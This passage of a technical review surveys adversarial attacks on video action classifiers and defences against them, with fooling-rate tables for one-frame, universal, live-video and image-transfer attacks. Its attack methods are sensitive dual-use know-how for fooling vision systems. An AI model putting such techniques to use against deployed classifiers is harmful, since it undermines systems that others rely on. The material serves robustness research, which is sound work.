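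Euclidean distance is a poor way to limit such shifts. Rotating a picture very slightly changes many pixel values a great deal, although the picture looks almost the same. Mu and colleagues instead used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions:

SSIM(x, x̂) = [(2μₓμₓ̂ + C₁)(2σₓₓ̂ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μₓ̂² + C₁)(σₓ² + σₓ̂² + C₂)]

Here x and x̂ are matching regions of the clean and altered frames, μ and σ² are a region's mean and variance, σₓₓ̂ is the covariance between the two regions, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Identical regions score 1. The attacker minimises λ(1 − SSIM) minus a loss that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label.

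The attacker must also choose which frame to alter. The attacker can't use gradients directly to make this choice, because a frame is either altered or not. DeepSAVA uses Bayesian optimisation instead. It selects a frame, optimises the noise and shifts for that frame, records the loss, and then uses the results so far to pick the frame with the largest expected improvement. This took about 16 seconds per clip, compared with 70 for trying all 40 frames. On a sample of 100 clips, both methods achieved the same fooling rates.

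Mu and colleagues attacked three classifiers: a CNN+LSTM, the image network Inception-v3, and I3D, a 3D convolutional network. They drew 200 test clips at random, cut each to 40 frames and allowed at most 100 optimisation steps. They also ran Wei and colleagues' noise-only attack on the first frame. With one altered frame, the fooling rates were:

| Dataset | Attack | CNN+LSTM | Inception-v3 | I3D |
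|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | Noise, first frame | 52.8% | 42.3% | 10.1% |
| UCF101 | Noise and shifts, first frame | 56.2% | 68.9% | 47.6% |
| UCF101 | Noise and shifts, best frame found | 57.2% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| HMDB51 | Noise, first frame | 95.2% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| HMDB51 | Noise and shifts, first frame | 99.3% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| HMDB51 | Noise and shifts, best frame found | 100% | 74.7% | 99.9% |

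The search more than doubled the fooling rate for I3D and barely changed it for the CNN+LSTM. For the CNN+LSTM, the search usually chose an early frame, so starting with frame 1 was already close to the best choice. One would expect this if the LSTM carries a change forward, because an early change can affect more of the later states. The result also independently supports the first-frame advantage, since the search could choose any frame. For the other two classifiers, the chosen position varied.

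The result for Inception-v3 is surprising because the network has no memory. If it averaged the frames' softmax values, the 2/T limit means that a 70% fooling rate would require most clips to have extremely small margins. The classifier more likely combined the frames in some other way, such as averaging features, where no comparable limit applies.

Mu and colleagues report a rate of 55.81% for the CNN+LSTM in the sample of 100 clips, but they must have left some clips out of the count. No whole number of successes out of 100 gives that figure, and the only fractions that do with 100 clips or fewer are 24/43 and 48/86. They probably left out the clips that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. If so, the rates measure the attack's effect more fairly than a count that includes existing errors would.

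DeepSAVA's advantage over the noise-only attack largely disappears for the CNN+LSTM when both attacks have the same distance limit. With an ℓ₂,₁ limit of 0.1 and up to 500 steps, the noise-only attack fooled the model on 58.57% of clips and DeepSAVA on 57.14%. With an SSIM limit of 0.94, both fooled it on 52.85%, but DeepSAVA took less than half the time.

Shifts may have a practical advantage that these rates don't measure. Mu and colleagues found that video compression could destroy added noise but preserved the effect of shifts. They also argue that viewers are unlikely to notice a distorted frame shown for 0.047 seconds, but they did not test this with viewers.

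### How stable the one-frame result is

Every one-frame attack on a UCF101 CNN+LSTM in the two papers succeeded on between 47% and 60% of clips. These attacks included noise, shifts, different size limits and a search over all frames. A cruder attack, which Mu and colleagues adapted from one that makes a whole video flicker, still succeeded on 48.5% of clips when applied to the first frame. Changing λ from 0.8 to 1.5 did not change DeepSAVA's success rate.

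The rates for four altered frames are also similar. Wei and colleagues reported 91.8%, while Mu and colleagues reported between 91.3% and 93.5%, depending on the type of attack. Altering four frames therefore fools the classifiers on most of the clips for which altering one frame had failed.

This agreement is less informative if both groups attacked the same network. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) direct users of their *DeepSAVA* code to a separate public repository for the UCF101 CNN+LSTM weights. If those weights came from the earlier work, the second paper shows that the measurement can be repeated, but not that a second LSTM has the same weakness.

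On HMDB51 the rate is 100%, and even the noise-only attack reaches 95.2%. The number of classes can't explain the increase, since HMDB51 has about half as many wrong labels as UCF101. Less accurate classifiers may be easier to fool because their margins are smaller, and two of the classifiers that Mu and colleagues trained had accuracies of only 43% and 47%. The rate differs by more than 40 points between the two datasets, so 57% is a poor estimate for CNN+LSTM classifiers in general.

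### Two rankings that seem to conflict

Wei and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and GRUs are easier to attack than plain recurrent networks. Mu and colleagues conclude that the CNN+LSTM is the most robust of their three classifiers. The two claims can both be true, because they compare the LSTM with different things:

| | Wei and colleagues | Mu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Plain recurrent, GRU and pooling networks | Inception-v3 and I3D |
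| Altered frames | First 20 of 40 | One of 40 |
| Choice of frame | Fixed | Bayesian search |
| Type of change | Noise | Noise and shifts |
| Conclusion about the LSTM | Easier to fool than a plain recurrent network | Harder to fool than either alternative |

In Mu and colleagues' results, the CNN+LSTM is the most robust classifier only on UCF101, and only after the frame search has found the best frame for each classifier. If the attacker uses noise and shifts on the first frame, I3D has the lowest fooling rate. If the attacker uses only noise on the first frame, the CNN+LSTM is the easiest of the three to fool. On HMDB51, the CNN+LSTM has the highest fooling rate in all three settings.

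The limit on optimisation steps explains another part of the difference. With at most 100 steps, noise on the first frame fooled I3D on 10.1% of UCF101 clips and the CNN+LSTM on 52.8%. With up to 500 steps and an ℓ₂,₁ limit of 0.1, the rates were 60% and 58.57%, so most of I3D's apparent resistance to noise had come from stopping the attack early. But the distance measure matters too. With up to 500 steps and an SSIM limit of 0.94, noise fooled I3D on only 12.9% of clips and the CNN+LSTM on 52.85%.

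Clean accuracy explains less of the difference in vulnerability between models. Mu and colleagues describe I3D as the most accurate of the three, yet it was the most vulnerable on UCF101 once the attacker could choose the frame. They suggest that I3D relies heavily on the structure of the whole clip, which makes some frames matter much more than others. Accuracy may matter more among recurrent networks. Their plain recurrent network reached a training accuracy of 65.16%, and the GRU reached 73.05%.

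Their own transfer test could have settled whether LSTMs are easier to fool than plain recurrent networks. They altered seven frames, kept the clips on which the white-box attack had succeeded and tried them on other networks. The part of the table that covers recurrent networks gives these rates for DeepSAVA:

| | Plain recurrent | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
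| LSTM | 41.38% | 100% | 85.34% |
| GRU | 56.03% | 84.75% | 100% |

Mu and colleagues write that the table's rows are the networks used to create the altered clips and its columns are the targets. If so, clips made on the LSTM and the GRU fooled the plain network in only 41.38% and 56.03% of attempts, respectively, while clips made on the plain network always fooled the other two. The plain network would then be the hardest to fool, as Wei and colleagues also found.

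Their conclusions, however, fit only the opposite reading, in which the rows are the targets. They write that clips made on the LSTM and the GRU fooled the plain network, and that the plain network was the easiest unseen target. They also describe I3D as the hardest target, and the low rates of 8.62% to 14.13% are in I3D's row.

The rates in DeepSAVA's full results also support the second reading. Every rate in the plain recurrent network's and GRU's columns fits a whole number of clips out of 116, but the rates within a row don't fit a common total. Each source network would have had its own set of successful clips, so a constant total within a column suggests that the columns represent the source networks.

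If so, the plain network was the easiest recurrent network to fool here, which contradicts the ranking by Wei and colleagues. One plausible reason is its lower accuracy. Another may be that the attack altered seven frames instead of 20, although altering fewer frames should have helped a network with a shorter memory. Neither paper tested equally accurate networks on the same clips with the same attack, so it is uncertain whether longer memory makes a video classifier easier to fool.

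### Training a classifier on attacked clips

Adversarial training adds attacked examples with their correct labels to a model's training data. It usually generates these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps and moves the result back inside the permitted limit after each one. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models*, developed a version based on DeepSAVA and report that it produced more robust video classifiers than training with PGD.

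Their code applies this to a CNN+LSTM by training Inception-v3 on attacked inputs, using that network to extract features from the clips, and then training the LSTM on those features. The attack gradients used for training therefore never pass through the LSTM.

Under the forget-gate derivation, this procedure can shrink the change that enters the memory, but nothing in it makes the memory lose a change faster. The LSTM could still learn a different decay, since it trains on new features. Testing whether the complete classifier is safer requires an attack that computes new perturbations through both networks after training. Testing only on clips perturbed for the old classifier would measure how well those perturbations transfer, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

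### State-space models

The experiments above cover plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They don't cover state-space models such as Mamba, a newer family that also carries a state from one step to the next. In a simplified form, each layer computes

hₜ = aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ is the input to the layer and aₜ controls how much of the old state survives, much like a forget gate. In Mamba, the layer calculates aₜ and Bₜ from its current input. An LSTM's gates also read the previous hidden state.

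This removes one of the routes by which a change can spread. If the inputs to a layer after step 1 stay the same, then

δh_T = a_T ⊙ a_T₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ a₂ ⊙ δh₁

is exact, whereas for an LSTM it ignores the reaction of the gates. The route returns when layers are stacked, because the first layer's altered outputs become the second layer's inputs and can change aₜ there.

The number of steps may matter more. An LSTM video classifier usually takes one step per frame, but a state-space model can cut each frame into patches and take one step per patch. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16, so 39 further frames add 7,644 steps. For half of a change to remain after that many steps, aₜ would have to average about 0.9999. A model that reads the clip in both directions would also carry a change from the last frame back to the first, so late frames would no longer be relatively safe,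 as they are in an ordinary LSTM. The fooling rates for LSTMs therefore can't replace direct tests of state-space models on video.

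## Experiments and benchmarks on video networks without recurrence

Altering one frame changed an LSTM classifier's label on roughly half of UCF101 clips, and the LSTM's memory carried the change into later frames. In tests, 3D convolutional networks, which have no recurrence, did not resist the attack much better. This suggests that the memory is not the reason one frame is enough.

Each filter in a 3D convolutional network spans a few frames, so a change to one frame reaches every output whose filter covers that frame. Each further layer can spread the change to more of the clip, both forwards and backwards in time, even though the network has no hidden state.

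### One altered frame out of 32

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Just One Moment*, 2020) attacked three video networks without recurrence, all trained on Kinetics-400. I3D extends the filters of an image network over time. SlowFast runs two networks side by side, one on all the frames and one on every fourth frame. The interaction-reduced channel-separated network (ir-CSN) splits each 3D convolution into parts that need less computation. The test set had 4,000 clips, ten for each class.

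The attack was white-box. It altered one frame by taking 30 signed gradient steps of size ε/30, and always used the frame position where that network had proved weakest. The fooling rates were:

| Network | Attacked frame | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

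At ε = 2, the attack changes each pixel value in one frame by at most 0.8% of its range and leaves the other 31 frames untouched. A one-frame attack can therefore succeed against a network without recurrence. These rates don't show that LSTMs are safer, because the LSTM tests used different clips and different limits on the attacker.

Clips that the networks already mislabelled probably didn't inflate the earlier fooling rates. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the one-frame attack on 1,900 clips that every network in their study had labelled correctly. It fooled I3D on 99.6%, SlowFast on 96.7% and ir-CSN on 90.1%, close to the earlier rates for ε = 8. It also fooled a fourth network, X3D, on 98.3%.

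Hwang and colleagues also ran Wei and colleagues' sparse attack on the three networks. It fooled I3D on 81% of clips, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN on 68%. Hwang and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the attack's reliance on an LSTM's memory. But the sparse attack penalises the size of the change instead of capping it at a fixed ε, so the two attacks weren't compared under the same constraint.

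The fooling rates apply to inputs of 32 frames. A ten-second Kinetics clip has 250 to 300 frames, so averaging predictions over several inputs, as LRCN does, would give the altered frame less weight.

### Why some frames are weaker than others

Hwang and colleagues attacked each of the 32 frame positions in turn. I3D was most vulnerable at every fourth frame from 3 to 31, and SlowFast at every fourth frame from 1 to 29. The attack's success rate varied much less across positions for ir-CSN.

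I3D's pattern comes from its first two layers. The first convolution combines five frames at a time and moves forward two frames between outputs. A pooling layer then keeps every second output. Their combined stride of 4 reduces 32 frames to eight sets of features. The convolution's average weight sizes for the five frames, in order, are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame has about 59% of the total.

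The weak positions follow from this arithmetic if the convolution adds two blank frames before the clip. Its first output then covers the two blanks and frames 1 to 3, so the heavily weighted fifth place falls on frame 3. The next output that survives pooling covers frames 3 to 7, and the last covers frames 27 to 31. The fifth places are therefore frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, which are the weak positions in the experiment. No surviving output covers frame 32, so altering it should have no effect.

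The stride also increases the effect of changing a single frame. If the network averages the eight sets of features, a change to one set shrinks to one eighth of its size, compared with one thirty-second if the network averaged 32 separate frames. In the DeepSAVA experiments, noise on the first frame rarely fooled the I3D network, while a search for the best frame succeeded almost every time. The unequal influence of different frame positions may also explain this result, although that network may have used different strides.

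In SlowFast, eight of the 32 frames go to both pathways, and these are the frames at the eight weak positions. The other 24 go only to the fast pathway, so altering one of them leaves the slow pathway's input clean.

The early layers of ir-CSN have a stride of 1 and treat all frames alike. At ε = 16, the fooling rate was at least 75.4% at every position in the clip. It was higher towards both ends, possibly because the blank padding there makes a perturbation stand out.

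Hwang and colleagues conclude that efforts to model time efficiently create the vulnerability. Their results support this as an explanation of where I3D and SlowFast are weak, but it explains less well why one frame is enough to fool a network. ir-CSN has neither the early strides nor the two pathways, and it was still fooled on 97% of clips at ε = 16. At ε = 2 it was the hardest of the three to fool, but it also has 152 layers against the others' 50, so the difference may not come from how it treats frames.

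An attacker can find the weakest frame without gradients. Hwang and colleagues also identified it by adding random noise of up to 64 units to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough.

### One perturbation for many clips

To make a universal perturbation, Hwang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many training clips at each step, so that each update would raise the loss for most of them. They then added the perturbation to one frame in each of 1,000 separate test clips. With 1,500 training clips and ε = 32, it fooled every network on more than 80% of the test clips.

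For I3D and SlowFast, computing the perturbation from all eight weak positions worked better than using only the weakest. The fooling rate then exceeded 90% with 500 or 1,000 training clips at every ε tested (32, 48 and 64), and 200 clips were enough when ε was 48 or 64.

These perturbations are much larger than those made for individual clips. An ε of 32 is one eighth of the pixel range, and the group's test with human viewers stopped at ε = 16.

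With live video, the attacker also doesn't know which frame the classifier will start reading from. I3D and SlowFast have weak positions at intervals of four, so Hwang and colleagues altered four frames in every 32, choosing frame numbers that leave different remainders when divided by 4. Their example uses frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 (remainders 1, 2, 3 and 0), and the pattern repeats from frame 33.

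| Classifier starts at | Altered positions within its clip | Weak position hit in I3D | Weak position hit in SlowFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1, 10, 19, 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Frame 2 | 9, 18, 23, 32 | 23 | 9 |
| Frame 3 | 8, 17, 22, 31 | 31 | 17 |
| Frame 4 | 7, 16, 21, 30 | 7 | 21 |

Starting the clip one frame later lowers every position by one, so the four remainders change places but all four are still present. Because 32 is divisible by 4, repeating the pattern doesn't change these remainders. Every possible clip therefore contains exactly one altered frame at a weak position. Altering the first four frames in every 32 works for the same reason. With perturbations computed from 1,000 clips, the fooling rate was above 70% in all cases.

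The schedule assumes that the classifier reads consecutive frames. If the classifier read every second frame, its weak positions would be eight frames apart in the original video, and the attacker would need to alter eight frames, one for each remainder when the frame number is divided by 8.

### Choosing frames and patches without gradients

In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) attacked four networks without using their weights. C3D is an early 3D convolutional network, and SlowFast is the two-pathway design described above. The temporal segment network (TSN) applies an image network to a few frames and averages the scores. The temporal shift module (TSM) does much the same but moves some of each frame's features to neighbouring frames. None of these networks is recurrent, but the attacker uses LSTMs to choose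 where to make changes.

One part of the attacking program goes through the clip and selects frames to alter. Another picks a large patch in each of those frames and then a smaller patch inside it. The program distorts the smaller patches with blur, random noise or "dead" pixels, submits the clip and receives a reward if the target's confidence in its original label falls. It repeats this until the label changes, then removes as many of the distortions as it can while the label stays wrong.

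The table shows success rates on clips that the targets had labelled correctly. Each range covers the three kinds of distortion, and AstFocus is the strongest of the earlier attacks in the comparison:

| Target | New attack, HMDB51 | AstFocus, HMDB51 | New attack, UCF101 | AstFocus, UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 83–90% | 100% | 84–94% | 96% |
| TSN | 94–98% | 96% | 91–96% | 99% |
| C3D | 95–100% | 92% | 81–96% | 90% |
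| SlowFast | 78–99% | 96% | 86–94% | 93% |

Ramesh Babu and colleagues claim higher success rates than earlier attacks, but the best variant of the new attack beat AstFocus in five of the eight comparisons and lost in the other three. The saving in queries is clearer, since with dead pixels the new attack needed between 203 and 2,602 queries on average, compared with 1,138 to 4,224 for AstFocus.

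The claim that larger patches need fewer queries is weaker, because smaller patches needed fewer in half of the eight comparisons. The reported perturbation sizes also need checking. On HMDB51, the three values for C3D are identical to those for TSM, which suggests a copying error.

The most important result here is for TSN, which passes nothing from one frame to another. The attack still succeeded on at least 91% of clips. A weakness in the image network is enough for an attack to succeed when the attacker can alter several frames. The paper doesn't report how many frames each attack altered, so it is unclear whether altering one would have been enough.

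### VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench to test models, attacks and defences under one protocol. None of its models is recurrent, so it can't show how recurrent classifiers compare with others. Its 14 attacks include gradient attacks, universal perturbations, small pixel shifts, changes of visual style and query-based black-box attacks, but not Hwang and colleagues' one-frame attack. All ten defences change the video before it reaches the classifier.

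The main results cover 19 of the 30 models, on a random set of 100 Kinetics-400 clips. The attacker aims for a chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, and takes account of any defence. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean clips and the attack success rate, averaged over the attacks:

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | Transformer | 80.0% | 49.5% |
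| TSM | Convolutional | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| TSN | Convolutional | 67.8% | 58.4% |
| TPN | Convolutional | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| ONE-PEACE | Transformer | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| Video Swin | Transformer | 74.8% | 62.0% |
| TSM with non-local layers | Convolutional | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Transformer | 84.1% | 66.0% |
| TimeSformer | Transformer | 75.2% | 66.1% |
| ILA | Transformer | 79.6% | 66.2% |
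| TANet | Convolutional | 60.6% | 67.0% |
| MViTv2 | Transformer | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| UniFormer | Transformer | 76.5% | 68.4% |
| UniFormerV2 | Transformer | 86.7% | 68.9% |
| VideoMAE | Transformer | 76.7% | 69.1% |
| C2D | Convolutional | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| ActionCLIP | Transformer | 66.9% | 72.4% |
| AMD | Transformer | 77.8% | 72.6% |
| R(2+1)D | Convolutional | 47.0% | 76.9% |

Accuracy on clean clips is only weakly related to resistance to attack. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.15. UniFormerV2 is the most accurate model, but attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on 13 of the others.

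Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends less on whether a model is convolutional or a transformer than on how it combines evidence over frames. The success rates support the first part of this claim. They average 65.8% for the 12 transformers, including models that mix attention with some convolution, and 64.3% for the seven convolutional models, with a spread of more than 20 points within each group.

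The second half of the claim is harder to establish. TSN and C2D both apply an image network to separate frames and combine the results by simple averaging or pooling, yet their success rates differ by 10.8 points. TSM adds an exchange of features between neighbouring frames, and its rate is only 3.5 points below TSN's. Adding non-local layers, a form of attention across the whole clip, raises TSM's rate by 9.3 points. That last comparison fits the claim, but the models in the table also differ in training and in the frames they use. A proper test would train the same network several times, changing only how it combines frames.

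Many of the differences are also small for a test of this size. For one attack on 68 correctly labelled clips, a success rate of 58% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Averaging over several attacks narrows the margin, but by less than if each attack used different clips. The published clean accuracies include 66.91% and 86.73%, although a fixed set of 100 clips can only give whole percentages. The averages must therefore pool runs that differed in some way, perhaps because some included a defence.

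TAdaFormer has a sizeable lead. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks on it are less reliable because it is designed to adjust its processing over time. However, attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of 18.9 of the 20 permitted iterations, compared with 12.5 for UniFormerV2, so more iterations might reduce its lead. They also changed the video more than attacks on any other model.

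The published defence results cover six simple changes to the input. Three of the seven attacks show the range. I-FGSM is the iterated gradient attack, Korhonen is an attack named after its first author, and StAdv shifts pixels slightly. The last column is worked out from the published rates (accuracy under attack divided by the share of attacks that failed):

| Defence | I-FGSM success | Korhonen success | StAdv success | Implied clean accuracy |
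|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 87.5% | 9.6% | 74% |
| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 24.5% | 3.9% | 74% |
| Flip | 92.6% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 49.1% | 8.6% | 68% |
| Rotation | 79.4% | 16.8% | 7.7% | 69% |
| Frame shuffling | 92.8% | 66.3% | 8.8% | 74% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 94.6% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 70% |

Cropping and resizing appears to work very well against the Korhonen attack but hardly at all against I-FGSM. Taking the median over neighbouring frames should remove a change that appears in only one frame, but the I-FGSM attack altered the whole clip, so this result doesn't test that idea.

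### Consistency checks and frame shuffling

An attacker who knows about the defence can treat it and the classifier as one model, compute gradients through both, and average over any random choices the defence makes.

*Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) describes a defence that estimates optical flow between consecutive frames and uses it to check whether they are consistent. The detector needs a flow estimate for each pair of frames, and it can detect tampering but can't recover the correct label.

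Such a detector should catch a one-frame attack relatively easily, because the frames on either side are clean. An attacker who knows about the detector could search for a perturbation that fools both it and the classifier. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later defence with a similar detector was tested only against black-box attacks. Its resistance to stronger attacks is therefore unclear.

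Frame shuffling relies on two observations by Hwang and colleagues. The first is that these networks need surprisingly little information about motion. The group took 1,900 clips that all four networks had labelled correctly and replaced all the frames of each clip with copies of a single frame. The networks still labelled between 62.3% and 69.4% of the clips correctly. The second is that a perturbation's effect depends heavily on its position in the clip. An attack on all the frames reduced I3D's accuracy to 0.3%, but accuracy rose to 61.1% when the group filled each attacked clip with copies of one of its own altered frames.

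The defence moves short runs of frames to random nearby positions and classifies the shuffled clip. It does this ten times and combines the results. For I3D, each run moves by one, two or three frames. The weak positions are four frames apart, so a perturbation made for one cannot be moved onto another. The defence requires ten passes through the classifier and lowers accuracy on clean clips, by 2.3 points for I3D and up to 11.9 for ir-CSN.

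Against the one-frame attack, shuffling frames raised accuracy from 0.4% to 97.7% for I3D and from 3.3% to 95.4% for SlowFast. X3D's accuracy recovered only to 48.3%, because perturbations still work on X3D after being moved to nearby frames.

Hwang and colleagues also tried an informed attack that averages gradients over many possible shuffles. I3D remained 97.6% accurate, higher than its 94.1% against an attacker who ignored the defence. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack instead, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed 94.1%, and the informed attack was probably too weak.

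In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling fails against stronger informed attacks. On Kinetics-400 clips, a SlowFast network with shuffling was 80% accurate against an uninformed gradient attack. Its accuracy fell to 4% when the attacker ran the real defence at every step but computed gradients as if the defence left the video unchanged, and to 3% when the attacker also averaged over random shuffles. Hwang and colleagues had reported 94.8% for SlowFast on the same dataset. The two groups may have set up the shuffling differently, but shuffling also gave almost no protection against I-FGSM in VCR-Bench. The informed attacks altered every frame, so shuffling remains untested against an informed one-frame attack.

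### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training has nothing to hide from an attacker, because the defence is the trained network itself. A white-box attack on that network is already an informed attack. Kinfu and Vidal trained a 3D convolutional network on UCF101 in this way and attacked it with tuned gradient steps. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
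|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Attacks with ε = 8 and the most damaging step size | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Attacks with ε = 8 and a step size of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| Attacks with ε rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |

The step size has a large effect on how much damage an attack does. Kinfu and Vidal found that the most damaging step for a given limit ε was about 0.2(ε + 1), or 1.8 when ε is 8. An evaluation with a poorly chosen step would underestimate how much damage an attacker can do. But training on the most damaging attacks gave worse results than training on weaker ones, for both clean and attacked clips. The best schedule raised ε gradually during training. With it, accuracy rose by about 27 points at ε = 8 and fell by about 31 points on clean clips.

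Another attack alters frames one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the label changes. It fooled the ordinary network on all 100 test clips. A network trained on several kinds of attack, including this one, was still 74.9% accurate against it, and its accuracy on clean clips barely fell. The trained network was 53.1% accurate against flickering colours, which its training did not include, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. This suggests that training helps most against the kinds of attack it includes.

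Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing time, because each training step needs new attacks on whole clips. Wang and colleagues use one gradient step per attack instead of several. This can fail on its own, because the network may learn to resist only single-step attacks. They therefore separate each video into coarse content and fine detail, move the detail to other frames and recombine the two before the attack. The network then can't rely on fine detail, where adversarial noise tends to concentrate. They also penalise the network for changing its prediction between mildly and strongly altered versions of a clip. They report nearly 490% faster training and an average accuracy of 41.05% against several strong attacks, 9.77 points higher than an earlier defence.

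Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the video before classification, leaving the classifier unchanged. Kinfu and Vidal trained a generator to turn attacked clips back into clean ones. An ordinary classifier given the generator's output was 81.6% accurate on clean clips and 59.8% accurate at ε = 8, far better than with adversarial training. But as they point out, their attack didn't include the generator, so they didn't test the defense against an attacker who knew about it.

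VideoPure, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates video by removing noise step by step. It encodes the clip, partly turns it into noise and then removes the noise again, which should remove the perturbation and leave the content intact. It keeps seven versions from this process and adjusts each to move it away from the attacked original while keeping neighbouring frames consistent. The classifier labels all seven versions, and VideoPure uses the most common label. This took 8.5 seconds per video on one graphics card, which is faster than the 37.8 seconds an older diffusion method took but still too slow for most live video.

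The tests of VideoPure used about 100 correctly labelled clips from each of two datasets, at ε = 4, and included informed attacks. Some of the results are implausibly good. On UCF101, a convolutional network with non-local layers behind VideoPure was 96% accurate on clean clips and 100% accurate under an informed gradient attack. Raising ε from 4 to 16 left accuracy under the informed attack at 100%, but reduced it from 94.1% to 73.3% under an uninformed one. The gradients in the informed attack evidently pointed the wrong way, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence is secure.

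A more cautious estimate, using the most successful attack in each test, informed or not, gives accuracies of 55.4% to 66.0% across the two networks and two datasets, compared with published averages of 78.9% to 85.9%. Even these figures may be too high, since an attacker could choose the best attack for each clip. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, left accuracy at 73.3%, but Jiang and colleagues could run it on only 30 clips because one part of it took 10.3 hours per video. VideoPure does much better than shuffling against these attacks, though nobody has shown how well a one-frame attack computed through the whole purification process would work.

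## Perturbations made on image models and applied to video

Most of the attacks described so far required access to the video classifier's weights or many queries to it. An attacker who has only an image model must compute a perturbation for each frame separately, reassemble the video and hope that it also fools the video classifier.

### Classifiers built on a public image network

A CNN+LSTM classifier is an especially easy target if its builders downloaded a public CNN and kept its weights frozen while they trained the LSTM. The attacker can download the same CNN, φ, and compute the exact feature vector vₜ = φ(xₜ) that the LSTM receives for each frame. The LSTM gets no other information about the clip, so changing the features of every frame changes everything it receives. Suppose the attacker could match the features of a clip x′ that shows another action:

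φ(xₜ + δₜ) = φ(x′ₜ) for every frame t

The LSTM would then compute the same hidden states and label as it does for x′. This holds for any LSTM weights, so the attacker wouldn't need to know them.

With a small ε, an exact match may be impossible, and the attacker may only be able to push the features away from their original values. That doesn't guarantee a new label, because some changes to the features don't affect the LSTM. For example, ResNet-101, a common image network, ends in 2,048 features, and an LSTM with 256 hidden units combines them into 1,024 numbers, 256 for each of the three gates and the candidate. At least 1,024 independent directions of change therefore have no effect on the LSTM. Still, on average, up to half of the squared length of a random change would lie in directions that do affect it.

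The closest test on an LSTM is in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which introduces V-BAD, an attack that uses image networks and queries to the target. The target was an LSTM on top of an ImageNet ResNet-101. The attack used three other ImageNet networks, which shared training data with the ResNet-101 but not weights. At each step, V-BAD computes a rough perturbation on the image networks, cuts it into 64 patches per frame, and queries the target to estimate how strongly, and with which sign, to apply each patch. The perturbation was limited to an ε of about 13.

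The table gives the average number of queries needed to cause any wrong label, with and without the image networks. At least 98% of the attacks succeeded in every case:

| Target | Dataset | Without image networks | With image networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | UCF101 | 8,674 | 784 |
| CNN+LSTM | HMDB51 | 684 | 197 |
| CNN+LSTM | Kinetics-400 | 1,181 | 293 |
| I3D | UCF101 | 5,143 | 3,642 |
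| I3D | HMDB51 | 1,863 | 1,152 |
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 1,496 | 1,012 |

The image networks cut the number of queries by a factor of 3.5 to 11 for the CNN+LSTM but only about 1.5 for I3D, as one would expect if the CNN+LSTM depends more directly on image features. The attack without image networks also needed some extra queries because it grouped pixels at random instead of in patches, but it did so for both targets, so this doesn't easily explain why the image networks helped so much more against the CNN+LSTM.

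A cleaner comparison on 20 UCF101 classes changed only the source of the rough perturbation. With random signs, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases and used an average of 107,499 queries. With a single image network, it succeeded in every case and used an average of 57,361. But before the queries corrected it, the image-based perturbation had a cosine similarity of about −0.0003 with the target's true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The image networks probably supplied useful local patterns, while the queries had to supply the sign and strength of each one. The V-BAD results therefore show that image models help an attacker against an LSTM, but not that their perturbations would work without queries.

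### Pushing image features away from the original

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, removed the queries. (The first author is Zhipeng Wei, not the Xingxing Wei of the sparse attack.) Their image-to-video attack, I2V, needs no label and never touches a video model. For each frame it minimises

cos( g(xₜ + δₜ), g(xₜ) ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

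Here g gives the features from a middle layer of an image network, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Middle layers worked better than early or late ones. The attack took 60 steps per frame with an ε of 16.

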